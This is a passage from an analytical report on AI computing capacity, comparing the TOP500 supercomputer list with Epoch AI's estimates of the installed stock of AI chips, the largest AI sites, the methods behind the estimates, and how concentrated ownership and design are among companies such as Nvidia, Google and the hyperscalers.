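This conversion assumes that every machine has the same ratio of 64-bit to 8-bit speed as Eagle, but few do. For some machines, the core counts on the list are enough to work out the number and type of chips, and H100e can then be calculated directly from the chips' specifications. Frontier's MI250X chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so their 16-bit speed is used.

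| Machine | Main chips | H100s implied by Rmax | H100e from chip specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | CPUs only | 56,400 | 0 |
| El Capitan | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 46,400 | 44,600 |
| Frontier | 38,400 AMD MI250X | 34,700 | 7,400 |
| Eagle | 14,400 Nvidia H100 | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Fugaku | CPUs only | 11,300 | 0 |
| CHIE-4 | 4,088 Nvidia B200 | 3,500 | 9,300 |

The figure of 500,000 H100s is too high partly because it includes CPU-only machines, which have no AI chips. If the CPU-only machines on the November 2025 list sustain about two thirds of their combined 3.05 exaflop/s peak on HPL, they and LineShine account for roughly 110,000 of the 500,000. Older AMD accelerators also raise the figure. Frontier's chips are fast at 64-bit precision but slow by current standards at low precision, so the conversion puts their capacity in H100e at nearly five times the actual figure.

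For Blackwell chips, however, HPL understates AI capacity. CHIE-4's B200s each sustain about 33 teraflop/s on HPL, less than Eagle's H100s, although their peak 8-bit speed is 2.3 times as high. An estimate of CHIE-4's AI capacity based on its HPL result would therefore be little more than a third of the real figure.

The estimate of 500,000 is more likely too high than too low. Blackwell machines would have to sustain about 3.2 exaflop/s on HPL to offset the CPU-only machines and Frontier. No machine in the top ten uses Blackwell, so Blackwell machines would have to account for a third of the combined Rmax of the other 490. In June, at most 75 of the 276 accelerated machines could have been Blackwell systems, because the rest used older Nvidia chips or AMD chips.

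The 2.5% figure also comes from comparing a November 2026 list with chips sold by the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. ITPro reports that the 96 large AI sites Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 had a combined 15.8 million H100e, 31 times the converted list. If such sites still held about 44% of the world's total, that total was around 36 million H100e, and the list's share was about 1.4%. Even if the list's true capacity were twice the converted figure, it would be equivalent to less than a tenth of the world's AI chips on any of these totals.

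### The largest AI sites

The gap is just as clear for single locations. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked these five sites highest by computing power:

| Site | Owner | H100e | IT power (MW) | Multiple of El Capitan's H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 33 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 | 23 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 | 18 |
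| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 17 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 17 |

Colossus 2 alone has about three times the computing capacity of the whole converted TOP500, and Stargate Abilene, which OpenAI uses, has twice the capacity of the converted TOP500. Fairwater Atlanta is equivalent to 53 Eagles. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. It is only a rough guide to computing capacity, since New Carlisle has more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less capacity in H100e.

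These figures are estimates, many of which Epoch AI derives from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Even if the computing figure for Colossus 2 were too high by that factor, the site would still have more than a million H100e.

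A more serious difficulty is that a site may not be a single machine. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings that share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them, and several users may share the chips. Colossus 2, for example, serves SpaceX, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic. Nobody has shown that all of its chips can work together on one problem, as LineShine's and El Capitan's processors did for hours. The multiples in the table are therefore a fair comparison of the amount of hardware, but not of how fast a single calculation could run.

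The order at the top also changes far more often than on the TOP500. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held it at some point between June 2025 and May 2026. New Carlisle had the most power of any site on 6 November 2026, but by the end of the month Colossus 2 had grown from 946 to 1,246 megawatts and overtaken it.

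### What the list is still good for

The list's defenders reply that it was never meant to measure AI, but to show which machines can apply enormous computing power to a single scientific problem. Atchley says that research programs on Frontier, not just the benchmark, have exceeded an exaflop/s. The engine makers GE and Safran used the machine to study turbulence around a new type of jet engine that has no outer casing and is too big for any wind tunnel. These examples are good evidence that exascale machines do more than win a benchmark. They are weaker support for HPL as a measure of science, since NCSA, which raised the objection, is itself a scientific center. According to ITPro, Jack Dongarra, one of the creators of Linpack, conceded in 2002 that the benchmark's weakness was "just one application and one number".

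The best argument for the list is probably its consistency. No other source has compared large computers in the same way since 1993. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, value it as a source of data on technological trends as well as a measure of performance. Even Pilz and colleagues, who reject it as a guide to AI supercomputers, call it a consistent, long-term way to compare traditional ones, and they relied on ten years of its entries for their own dataset. Estimates based on sales or satellite images have no comparable history, and none of their figures come from testing a machine's speed.

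Erich Strohmaier, one of the TOP500's authors, acknowledged the gap in 2024, saying there was "a huge market out there, which we are not covering" and calling for better benchmarks to include it (HPCwire, *ISC 2024 Takeaways*, 2024). Those benchmarks would need the AI industry's participation, which the TOP500 has mostly failed to get. In Lockwood's view (*SC'25 recap*, 2025), even supercomputing specialists were losing interest in a single performance score by November 2025. A year later, the TOP500 cited Epoch AI's figures on the hyperscalers as evidence of the shift to AI data centers.

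## How the installed stock of AI chips is estimated

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips. Chip designers rarely publish how many they have sold, and owners rarely say how many they have, so researchers have to estimate the total. They can estimate how many chips were sold from the designers' revenue, or they can find data centers and estimate how many chips each one holds. Epoch AI mainly uses revenue to estimate installed capacity, and uses the data center method for single sites.

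### From revenue to chips

Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power and reports its revenue from data center computing products every quarter. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models according to what Nvidia's executives said about sales in that quarter. Dividing by an estimated price gives the number of chips:

chips of one model = hardware revenue × that model's share of it ÷ average price

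In the quarter ending January 2025, for example, Blackwell chips brought in about $11 billion. Epoch AI estimates that early Blackwell chips cost between $33,000 and $42,000 each, so this revenue corresponds to roughly 260,000 to 330,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), for a total of roughly 650,000 to 830,000 H100e.

The price per chip is the least certain input. Press and analyst estimates for the H100 alone range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the cost of the server around the chip. Complete servers bring in more revenue per chip than chips sold singly, and Nvidia doesn't say how many of each it sells.

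Epoch AI handles such uncertainty with Monte Carlo sampling. A program draws a price, a revenue split and the other uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result becomes the estimate, and the middle 90% of results become the published range. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives 147,645 A100 chips for the first quarter of 2022, with a range from 113,423 to 191,482. Epoch AI says most of the ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. They cover only the errors that Epoch AI included, so a wrong assumption can still put the true number outside them.

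Google's TPUs need a different calculation, because until 2026 Google was their only buyer and they had no market price. Broadcom, which supplies them, had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom AI chips, and Google probably accounted for 90% of the custom chip revenue, or roughly $12 billion. To convert this revenue into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the production cost, which includes memory and packaging. At a gross margin of 60%, the production cost is 40% of the price, so a TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make sells for about $12,500. Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000. Two outside estimates are close to this, but a third is $8,000, and at that price the same revenue would correspond to 50% more chips.

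For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips, and SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. Epoch AI uses a figure close to SemiAnalysis's because that estimate is much more detailed. The choice greatly affects China's estimated total but has little effect on the world's, since even the higher figure equals only about 530,000 H100e.

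Some chips are missing from the estimates, including Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA, Intel's Gaudi and chips from startups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks they make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, although it has researched most of these companies only briefly.

### How the estimates compare with companies' own counts

Companies have occasionally published numbers that can be used to test the method. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said how many Hopper (H100 and H200) and Blackwell chips the company had shipped outside China. Amazon gave a figure for its Trainium2 chips in February 2026, a month after Epoch AI published an estimate.

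| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% |

The Hopper result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's statement. It reports no such adjustment for Blackwell, where its estimate is 15% too low. The two errors partly cancel when the chips are converted to H100e, and Epoch AI's total of about 10.7 million is 7% below Huang's 11.5 million.

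The Trainium2 estimate was much worse. Epoch AI had no revenue figures, so it started from two Amazon campuses that it thought held about a million of the chips and guessed what share of the total that was. Its estimate of 2.5 million chips in total implied a share of 40%, but Amazon's figure, which Epoch AI now uses, implies more than 70%. The error was about 0.7 million H100e, which is less than 4% of the world total but a large part of the estimate for Amazon.

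### From chips to owners

Nvidia's total chip sales aren't enough to work out who has the chips. Its filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers without naming them, and many of these are server assemblers that pass the chips on. The comments it makes with its quarterly results are more useful. For much of 2025, Nvidia said large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes these companies to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia said its top five customers of this kind, now including Meta, accounted for slightly over 50% of that revenue.

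Epoch AI divides this total among the companies using two outside estimates. Bloomberg analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google. The research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia chips each company bought in 2024, from 485,000 for Microsoft to 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI converts Omdia's counts to percentages, averages them with Bloomberg's and adjusts for the 12% of Nvidia's revenue that did not come from data centers. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of data center revenue, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each.

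These analyst estimates stop in early 2025. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so the estimates don't cover the buyers of most of the installed Nvidia chips. Epoch AI fills the gap using the companies' capital expenditure (capex), their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. It raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capex in 2025 than in 2024. That seems unlikely, since AI was probably the main reason Meta's spending was growing so fast. Epoch AI puts Oracle's share at 7 to 8%. Oracle's capex was about half of Meta's, which would suggest 6%, but Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its capex on computing equipment.

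Capex can reveal large errors but not small ones. When Epoch AI estimated shares of Nvidia purchases directly from capex, it got about 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta, two to three percentage points below the shares it uses. The method works even worse for Amazon, whose capex also covers warehouses, and for Google, which also spends heavily on TPUs.

A company's share of Nvidia's revenue also differs from its share of the chips, because large buyers get discounts. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. Suppose hyperscalers buy a share h of all chips at a discount d, and everyone else pays the full price p. Then

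average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − h×d)

Dividing a hyperscaler's spending by this average gives too few chips, because the hyperscaler actually paid p(1 − d) for each. To correct the count, Epoch AI multiplies it by the ratio of the two prices:

p(1 − h×d) ÷ p(1 − d) = (1 − h×d)/(1 − d)

With h = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the factor is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. With a 5% discount, it is 1.03. Microsoft accounted for 21% of the revenue, so it bought about 22% of the chips. Epoch AI's 50% is a share of revenue, while h is a share of chips, but this difference changes the factor by less than 0.01.

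Custom chips are easier to assign to owners. Epoch AI assigns Amazon every Trainium and Google every TPU sold through 2025. It will have to change the rule for TPUs, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom and could own 10 to 20% of those produced in 2026. AMD's chips are harder to assign, because the only breakdown by customer is Omdia's for 2024, which attributes about half of the MI300X chips sold to Meta. For 2025, Epoch AI uses a range of 30 to 60% for Meta's share.

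### CoreWeave, from megawatts to chips

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, publishes enough about itself for a more direct calculation. It told US regulators that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. If it retired no chips in between, it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts:

290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 chips ≈ 1,472 watts per chip

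Almost all of these must have been H100s or H200s, since Nvidia sold very few Blackwell chips before the end of 2024. The chip itself uses less than half of this power, and the CPUs, memory, networking and other computing equipment around it use the rest. Epoch AI also calculated the figure from the specifications of an H100 server and got 1,454 watts, so it is probably about right.

In 2025, CoreWeave reported its power capacity every quarter but not its number of chips. Capacity rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. The additional 490 megawatts would supply 333,000 chips at 1,472 watts each, but by then CoreWeave was installing many Blackwell chips, which need 2,080 to 2,258 watts each. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and installed them after a delay that shrank during the year from three months to about five weeks. On these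 assumptions, CoreWeave added about 247,000 chips in 2025, for a total of 497,000, or 781,000 H100e.

Epoch AI checks this against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumes that an H100 or H200 rents for $2 an hour and a Blackwell chip for $3, and that customers rent 80% of the capacity. CoreWeave should then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, and it actually earned $5.1 billion. The match is good but doesn't test much. The chips CoreWeave already had at the start of the year would have earned

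249,000 chips × $2 × 8,760 hours × 80% ≈ $3.5 billion

Chips whose number CoreWeave had itself disclosed account for 70% of the predicted revenue. So if Epoch AI's count for 2025 were a quarter too high, the prediction would change by only about 7%, and a slightly different rental price could hide that error.

A second check applies Stargate Abilene's computing capacity per megawatt to CoreWeave. Abilene is a poor comparison because it uses Blackwell chips, while about half of CoreWeave's chips were older. In March 2026, Epoch AI put Abilene at 864 H100e per megawatt, which would give CoreWeave 734,000 H100e. By November, the estimates for Abilene implied 1,237 H100e per megawatt, which would give CoreWeave more than a million.

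Epoch AI's final figure for CoreWeave, 852,000 H100e, includes chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. The description of the method gives these as 79,000 GPUs, but the correct figure is probably 79,000 H100e, because the chips were waiting for 60 to 80 megawatts of new capacity, enough for only about 30,000 Blackwell chips.

### Counting sites instead of sales

Pilz and colleagues compiled a catalogue of individual AI supercomputers, published in April 2025. They treated all the AI chips on one campus as a single system and included it if it had at least 1% of the performance of the largest system of its time. They used a language model to extract names and chip counts from web pages they had collected, then checked the resulting candidates, about 2,500 in total, by hand. After removing planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful cases, they based their analysis on 470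 systems.

The catalogue compiled by Pilz and colleagues is missing 80 to 90% of capacity, and the missing part differs systematically from the part they found. They estimate that they found 20 to 37% of all H100s, but only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China and none of Apple's chips. Nvidia and AMD like to publicize large installations to impress customers, whereas Google has little reason to advertise TPUs that it uses itself. Scaling the whole catalogue up by a factor of five or ten would therefore attribute far too many chips to Meta and far too few to Google. Pilz and colleagues avoid comparing individual companies for this reason.

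They are more confident in broad trends, such as the rise in companies' share of AI supercomputer performance from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Companies disclose less about their machines than governments do, so the data probably understate this shift.

Epoch AI's data center tracking depends less on what owners announce, because large buildings are hard to hide. Epoch AI learns of sites from news reports, permits and databases, then checks satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, since a warehouse or factory rarely has all three. Repeated images show when the roofs go on and the cooling units arrive.

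The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing a building can support, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of several hundred products to relate the size and number of a unit's fans to the heat it can remove. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute carry away 4,396 watts:

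144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The last step is to divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If the owner hasn't said which chips a building contains, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100e for the whole site in September 2026.

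Few sites can be checked so cleanly. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, although they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling estimates with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had tuned the model to those same figures, so the errors at new sites may well be larger.

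Outsiders can't easily repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method lacks detail on how to analyze satellite images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its data center model privately.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the tracked sites held 46% of the world's operating AI capacity, with a 90% range from 30 to 79%. The world total comes from Epoch AI's own estimates of chip sales, so the tracking can't independently confirm it. Epoch AI also uses data center records to estimate xAI's holdings and part of Amazon's, and uses its ownership data to help identify the chips in other data centers. It avoids using the same evidence in both directions, but agreement between the two datasets is weaker support than agreement between two separate research groups would be.

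### Sold chips and running chips

Many of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million were running if chips take three months to go from sale to use, and 12 million if they take six.

There is little evidence on the actual delay. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it could deploy chips within weeks of getting access to a data center. The full delay is longer for chips that go to a server assembler first, and it also varies by product. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many Blackwell installations for months in early 2025.

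Applying one delay to every chip can also give the wrong answer. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which two thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. If cumulative sales triple every year, a uniform one-year delay would imply that only a third of all chips sold are running. In fact all of the quickly installed chips would be running, plus a third of the others:

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 56%

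The figure of 12 million is therefore probably too low, unless nearly every chip really took six months.

Delays also affect comparisons between owners. Assuming the same range of delays for both companies, Epoch AI estimates that 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were operational at the end of 2025. Google's percentage is lower because its stock had grown faster.

OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it rents, which provides a check on capacity in use. Its 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 convert to about 1.74 million H100e. Epoch AI gets 1.64 million, 6% less, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and the rental prices of the time. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method gives 506,000. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold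 by the spending method.

### Chips that are hard to assign or count

For simplicity, Epoch AI assigns all of Colossus 2 to xAI, now part of SpaceX, although outside investors own part of it. At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Epoch AI counts the chips as Oracle's, but someone counting by who controls the buildings might reasonably assign them differently.

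Owners' figures also refer to different stages of delivery. Epoch AI counts most of xAI's chips only when they start running, but includes CoreWeave's uninstalled chips. The ownership totals exclude Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

Retired chips affect the estimate less. Nvidia's computing revenue in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion. If all of it had come from A100s at about $12,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about 900,000 chips, or 300,000 H100e. Scrapping them all would reduce the stock at the end of 2025 by 1.5%. Retirements will have a larger effect once the far more numerous chips bought in 2023 and 2024 reach the end of their lives.

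Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. The top of Epoch AI's range for those that reached China in 2024 and 2025 is more than five times the bottom. Smuggling changes who has the chips but not the world total, because Nvidia had already recorded the sales. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips came from assemblers and smaller cloud companies, not hyperscalers.

Perhaps the most serious weakness of public estimates is that they rely on the same few sources. Bloomberg and Omdia supply most of the evidence on who buys Nvidia's chips, and Omdia alone supplies the evidence on who buys AMD's. SemiAnalysis supplies the figure for the hyperscalers' discount and much of the data on Huawei. When Pilz and colleagues estimated how many of Microsoft's chips they had missed, they used a figure of 19% for Microsoft's share of Nvidia's business, the same as Bloomberg's. If Bloomberg's figure is wrong,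 several estimates that appear independent are also wrong.

### Which conclusions survive

Five hyperscalers would still own most of the world's AI computing power even if several of the estimates were wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that they owned 71% at the end of 2025, or about 14.2 million of 20 million H100e. If they own only half of Nvidia's 13 million H100e instead of the estimated 60%, their holdings fall by 1.3 million. Using the low end of the range for Google's TPUs removes 0.7 million from both their holdings and the world total. The third assumption is that the chips Epoch AI doesn't track make up 10% of the world's capacity and that the five own none of them, although they certainly own some. Under all three assumptions, the five would still own 57%. Installation delays would change this only if the five took much longer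 than other owners to get their chips running.

The estimate of the stock's rough size is also fairly reliable, because Nvidia's audited revenue limits the error in its largest part. A total of 20 million H100e could plausibly be off by several million, but not by a factor of ten. These errors are also too small to account for the difference between the installed stock and the TOP500.

Rankings of companies with similar totals are much less reliable. Epoch AI attributes 8% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue to Amazon and 8% to Google, but these are rounded averages, and some of the underlying estimates put Amazon ahead while others put Google ahead. Estimates of who uses the chips are even less reliable, because they also depend on how companies divide their chips internally. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind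 at 1.6 million, but the range for DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so either could have had more.

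## How concentrated the stock is among chip designers, owners and users

Nvidia designed the chips that provide about two thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity. But no company owns much more than a quarter of that capacity, and no AI developer used more than about 15% of the chips running at the end of 2025.

### Owners

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its figures for the following quarter were not yet final. Epoch AI gives 90% ranges for Google and Meta. The single figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reports the same ownership data. The single figures for CoreWeave and xAI come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners.

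| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e | 90% range | Share of world total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 | 25% | TPU (75%), Nvidia (25%) |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | – | 17% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | – | 12.5% | Nvidia, Trainium |
| Meta | 2.31 | 1.87–2.84 | 11.5% | Nvidia (80%), AMD (20%) |
| Oracle | just over 1 | – | 5% | Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 | 4% | Nvidia |
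| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | – | 3% | Nvidia |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 | – | 5% | Huawei, Nvidia |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 | – | 16% | mostly Nvidia |

Google's first place looks secure, since even the bottom of its range is well above Microsoft's figure. But Google ranks first because of its own chips. Its Nvidia chips amount to only 1.2 million H100e, less than Meta's 1.8 million. Amazon also relies heavily on its own chip, and about half of its capacity is probably Nvidia chips. Network World attributes that half to AMD, but Epoch AI knows of no large AMD purchases by Amazon.

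Amazon and Meta are close enough that their order could be wrong. Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that overlapping ranges alone don't prove this. Much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and an error there would move both companies' estimates in the same direction. The ranking depends more on how Nvidia's sales divide between them, and the public evidence on that is thin for 2025.

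The hyperscalers' combined share was 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google accounts for much of the increase since then. Its capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2025, from 1.36 million H100e, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Some of the increase may come from the data, which include TPUs only from late 2022. Leaving out older TPUs lowers Google's share of the small stock of early 2024 more than its share of the much larger stock at the end of 2025.

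Some early reports on the ownership data give the hyperscalers' share as lower than 71%. Network World, for example, wrote "more than 60%" in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes an error, corrected on 15 April, that counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other" and added about a million H100e to the world total. With that error, the hyperscalers' share would have been about 68%.

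The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the hyperscalers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia supports neoclouds, in some cases by investing in them, to keep a few powerful customers from dominating the market.

Ownership is much more scattered outside the hyperscalers. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, but it owns only about 4% of the world's capacity. xAI has nearly all of its chips at two sites near Memphis. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for AI training in September 2025, or 0.6% of the world total. The rest belongs to dozens of smaller neoclouds, companies that buy chips for their own use, and research institutions.

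### From public to private owners

In the catalogue by Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Governments kept building new machines, but companies bought chips on a scale that no research budget could match. Microsoft's capital expenditure in 2025 was about $110 billion and Meta's was $72 billion. El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the TOP500, has 44,600 H100e, or about 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. AMD designed the machine's chip, the MI300A, mainly for scientific computing. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put total sales of that chip through March 2025 at about 113,000 H100e, a fifth of what xAI had in Memphis by the end of 2025.

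Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support to strengthen their countries' AI capabilities. These projects supplied about 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. According to Epoch AI, companies rather than governments own most of the chips in these projects, and many of these companies are neoclouds. The governments mostly sponsor the private owners.

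Companies outside the technology industry have also been moving away from their own data centers. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported by Network World, on-premises facilities held 56% of the world's data center capacity in 2018 and 32% in 2026, when large cloud and internet companies held 48%. These figures cover all kinds of computing and more operators than the five hyperscalers, so AI capacity is considerably more concentrated than total data center capacity.

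### Designers

The table below shows each designer's share, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales through September 2025 and from Voronoi's *Ranked* for the fourth quarter. The estimates for Trainium2 are scaled down to match the 1.4 million chips that Amazon later disclosed.

| Designer | Million H100e sold, 2022–2025 | Share of stock | Share of 2024 sales | Share of 2025 sales |
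|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | 67% | 65% | 65% |
| Google | 3.8 | 18% | 14% | 21% |
| AMD | 1.2 | 6% | 11% | 5% |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Epoch AI's round totals, 13 million H100e for Nvidia and 20 million for the world, give Nvidia 65% of the stock instead of 67%.

Nvidia's share of the same data was 95% at the end of 2022, but much of the apparent steep decline since then comes from gaps in the early data. The 2022 data cover only Nvidia and, for the last three months, Google. Data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024. In the two years with figures for all five designers, Nvidia's share of newly sold capacity did not fall. Google's share rose by about six percentage points, and AMD's fell by about as much.

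Nvidia's share may fall in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports a forecast that shipments of custom AI chips will grow by 44.6% that year and GPU shipments by 16.1%. But similar growth in Google's chips in 2025 did not reduce Nvidia's overall share, so the forecast is weak evidence for a lasting decline.

### Why companies design their own chips

The main reason is cost. Epoch AI lists a price of about $37,000 for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with the computing power of 2.53 H100s. Google pays Broadcom around $12,000 for a TPUv7, which counts as 2.33 H100s. So the price of one H100e is

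B200: $37,000 ÷ 2.53 ≈ $14,600

TPUv7: $12,000 ÷ 2.33 ≈ $5,200

Amazon's Trainium2, at about $4,000 and 0.67 H100e, comes to around $6,000.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make and a TPUv7 about $5,000. Most of the difference in their prices is Nvidia's profit margin. In 2025, Google bought TPUs equal in peak capacity to about 2.8 million H100s for $12 to 13 billion. The same capacity would have cost about $41 billion at the B200's price.

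The real saving is smaller because Nvidia's average price includes some server parts, and Google has to pay its own chip engineers and write its own software. Servers, buildings and electricity also cost money whichever chip a company chooses. SemiAnalysis takes more of these costs into account and estimates that an hour of TPUv7 time still costs Google 44% less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar peak speed.

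A company can also design a chip to suit its own work. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips to run models for Facebook and Instagram. Meta doesn't intend them to replace GPUs, and in February 2026 it agreed to buy millions more chips from Nvidia. A third motive for designing chips is to depend less on one supplier, which may run short or raise its prices.

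These benefits are hard to get, even for rich companies. Microsoft's first AI chip, the Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale. Its successor was about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes. Tesla spent years on a training chip called Dojo, then disbanded the team in August 2025. A new design also has a large fixed cost, so it makes sense only for a company that will use a great many chips. This is probably why the successful in-house designers are also among the largest owners.

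Companies that design their own chips still depend on suppliers. Most hire a specialist to turn their architecture into a chip that a factory can produce. Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of that business, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom works with Google, Meta and OpenAI, among others, while Marvell works with Amazon and Microsoft. TSMC makes the chips for all of these companies, as it does for Nvidia. Epoch AI's data list Google as the designer of the TPU, so they don't show Broadcom's share of the world's AI chips.

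Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, but still buys Nvidia chips, partly because cloud customers often want chips their software already runs on. One industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI says Google also buys them because it can't get enough TPUs to fill its data centers.

### What changes when Google sells TPUs

Through 2025, a customer who wanted to use TPUs had to rent them from Google. Anthropic's direct order from Broadcom ends that arrangement. Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of one gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic in 2026. At about 1,700 watts per chip, including its share of the server and network, this is

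1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,700 watts ≈ 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e

That is more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. If the deliveries go as planned, Anthropic, which has owned almost no chips, will become one of the larger owners in the world. The order is worth $21 billion, about three times what 600,000 bare chips would cost at Google's price. The difference is probably due to complete racks, later deliveries or a higher price.

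Nvidia now faces more direct competition from Google. While Google kept its TPUs to itself, they reduced Nvidia's sales to Google, but other buyers could not install them in their own data centers. A developer with enough money and engineers can now ask for a competing offer. Tom's Hardware reports that in February 2026 Meta was in talks about TPUs worth billions of dollars.

When Google sells TPUs to Anthropic, it gives up the power to decide who uses them and on what terms, but it still decides what the next generation can do and supplies much of the software. Google also competes with Anthropic in AI models, and while supply is short, each TPU it sells to Anthropic is one it can't install itself. Its willingness to sell may therefore depend on how badly its own laboratory and cloud business need chips.

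A sale of this kind makes the stock look less concentrated in the ownership statistics, because a new owner takes a share that would otherwise have gone to the largest owner. The chip designers' shares stay the same.

### Users

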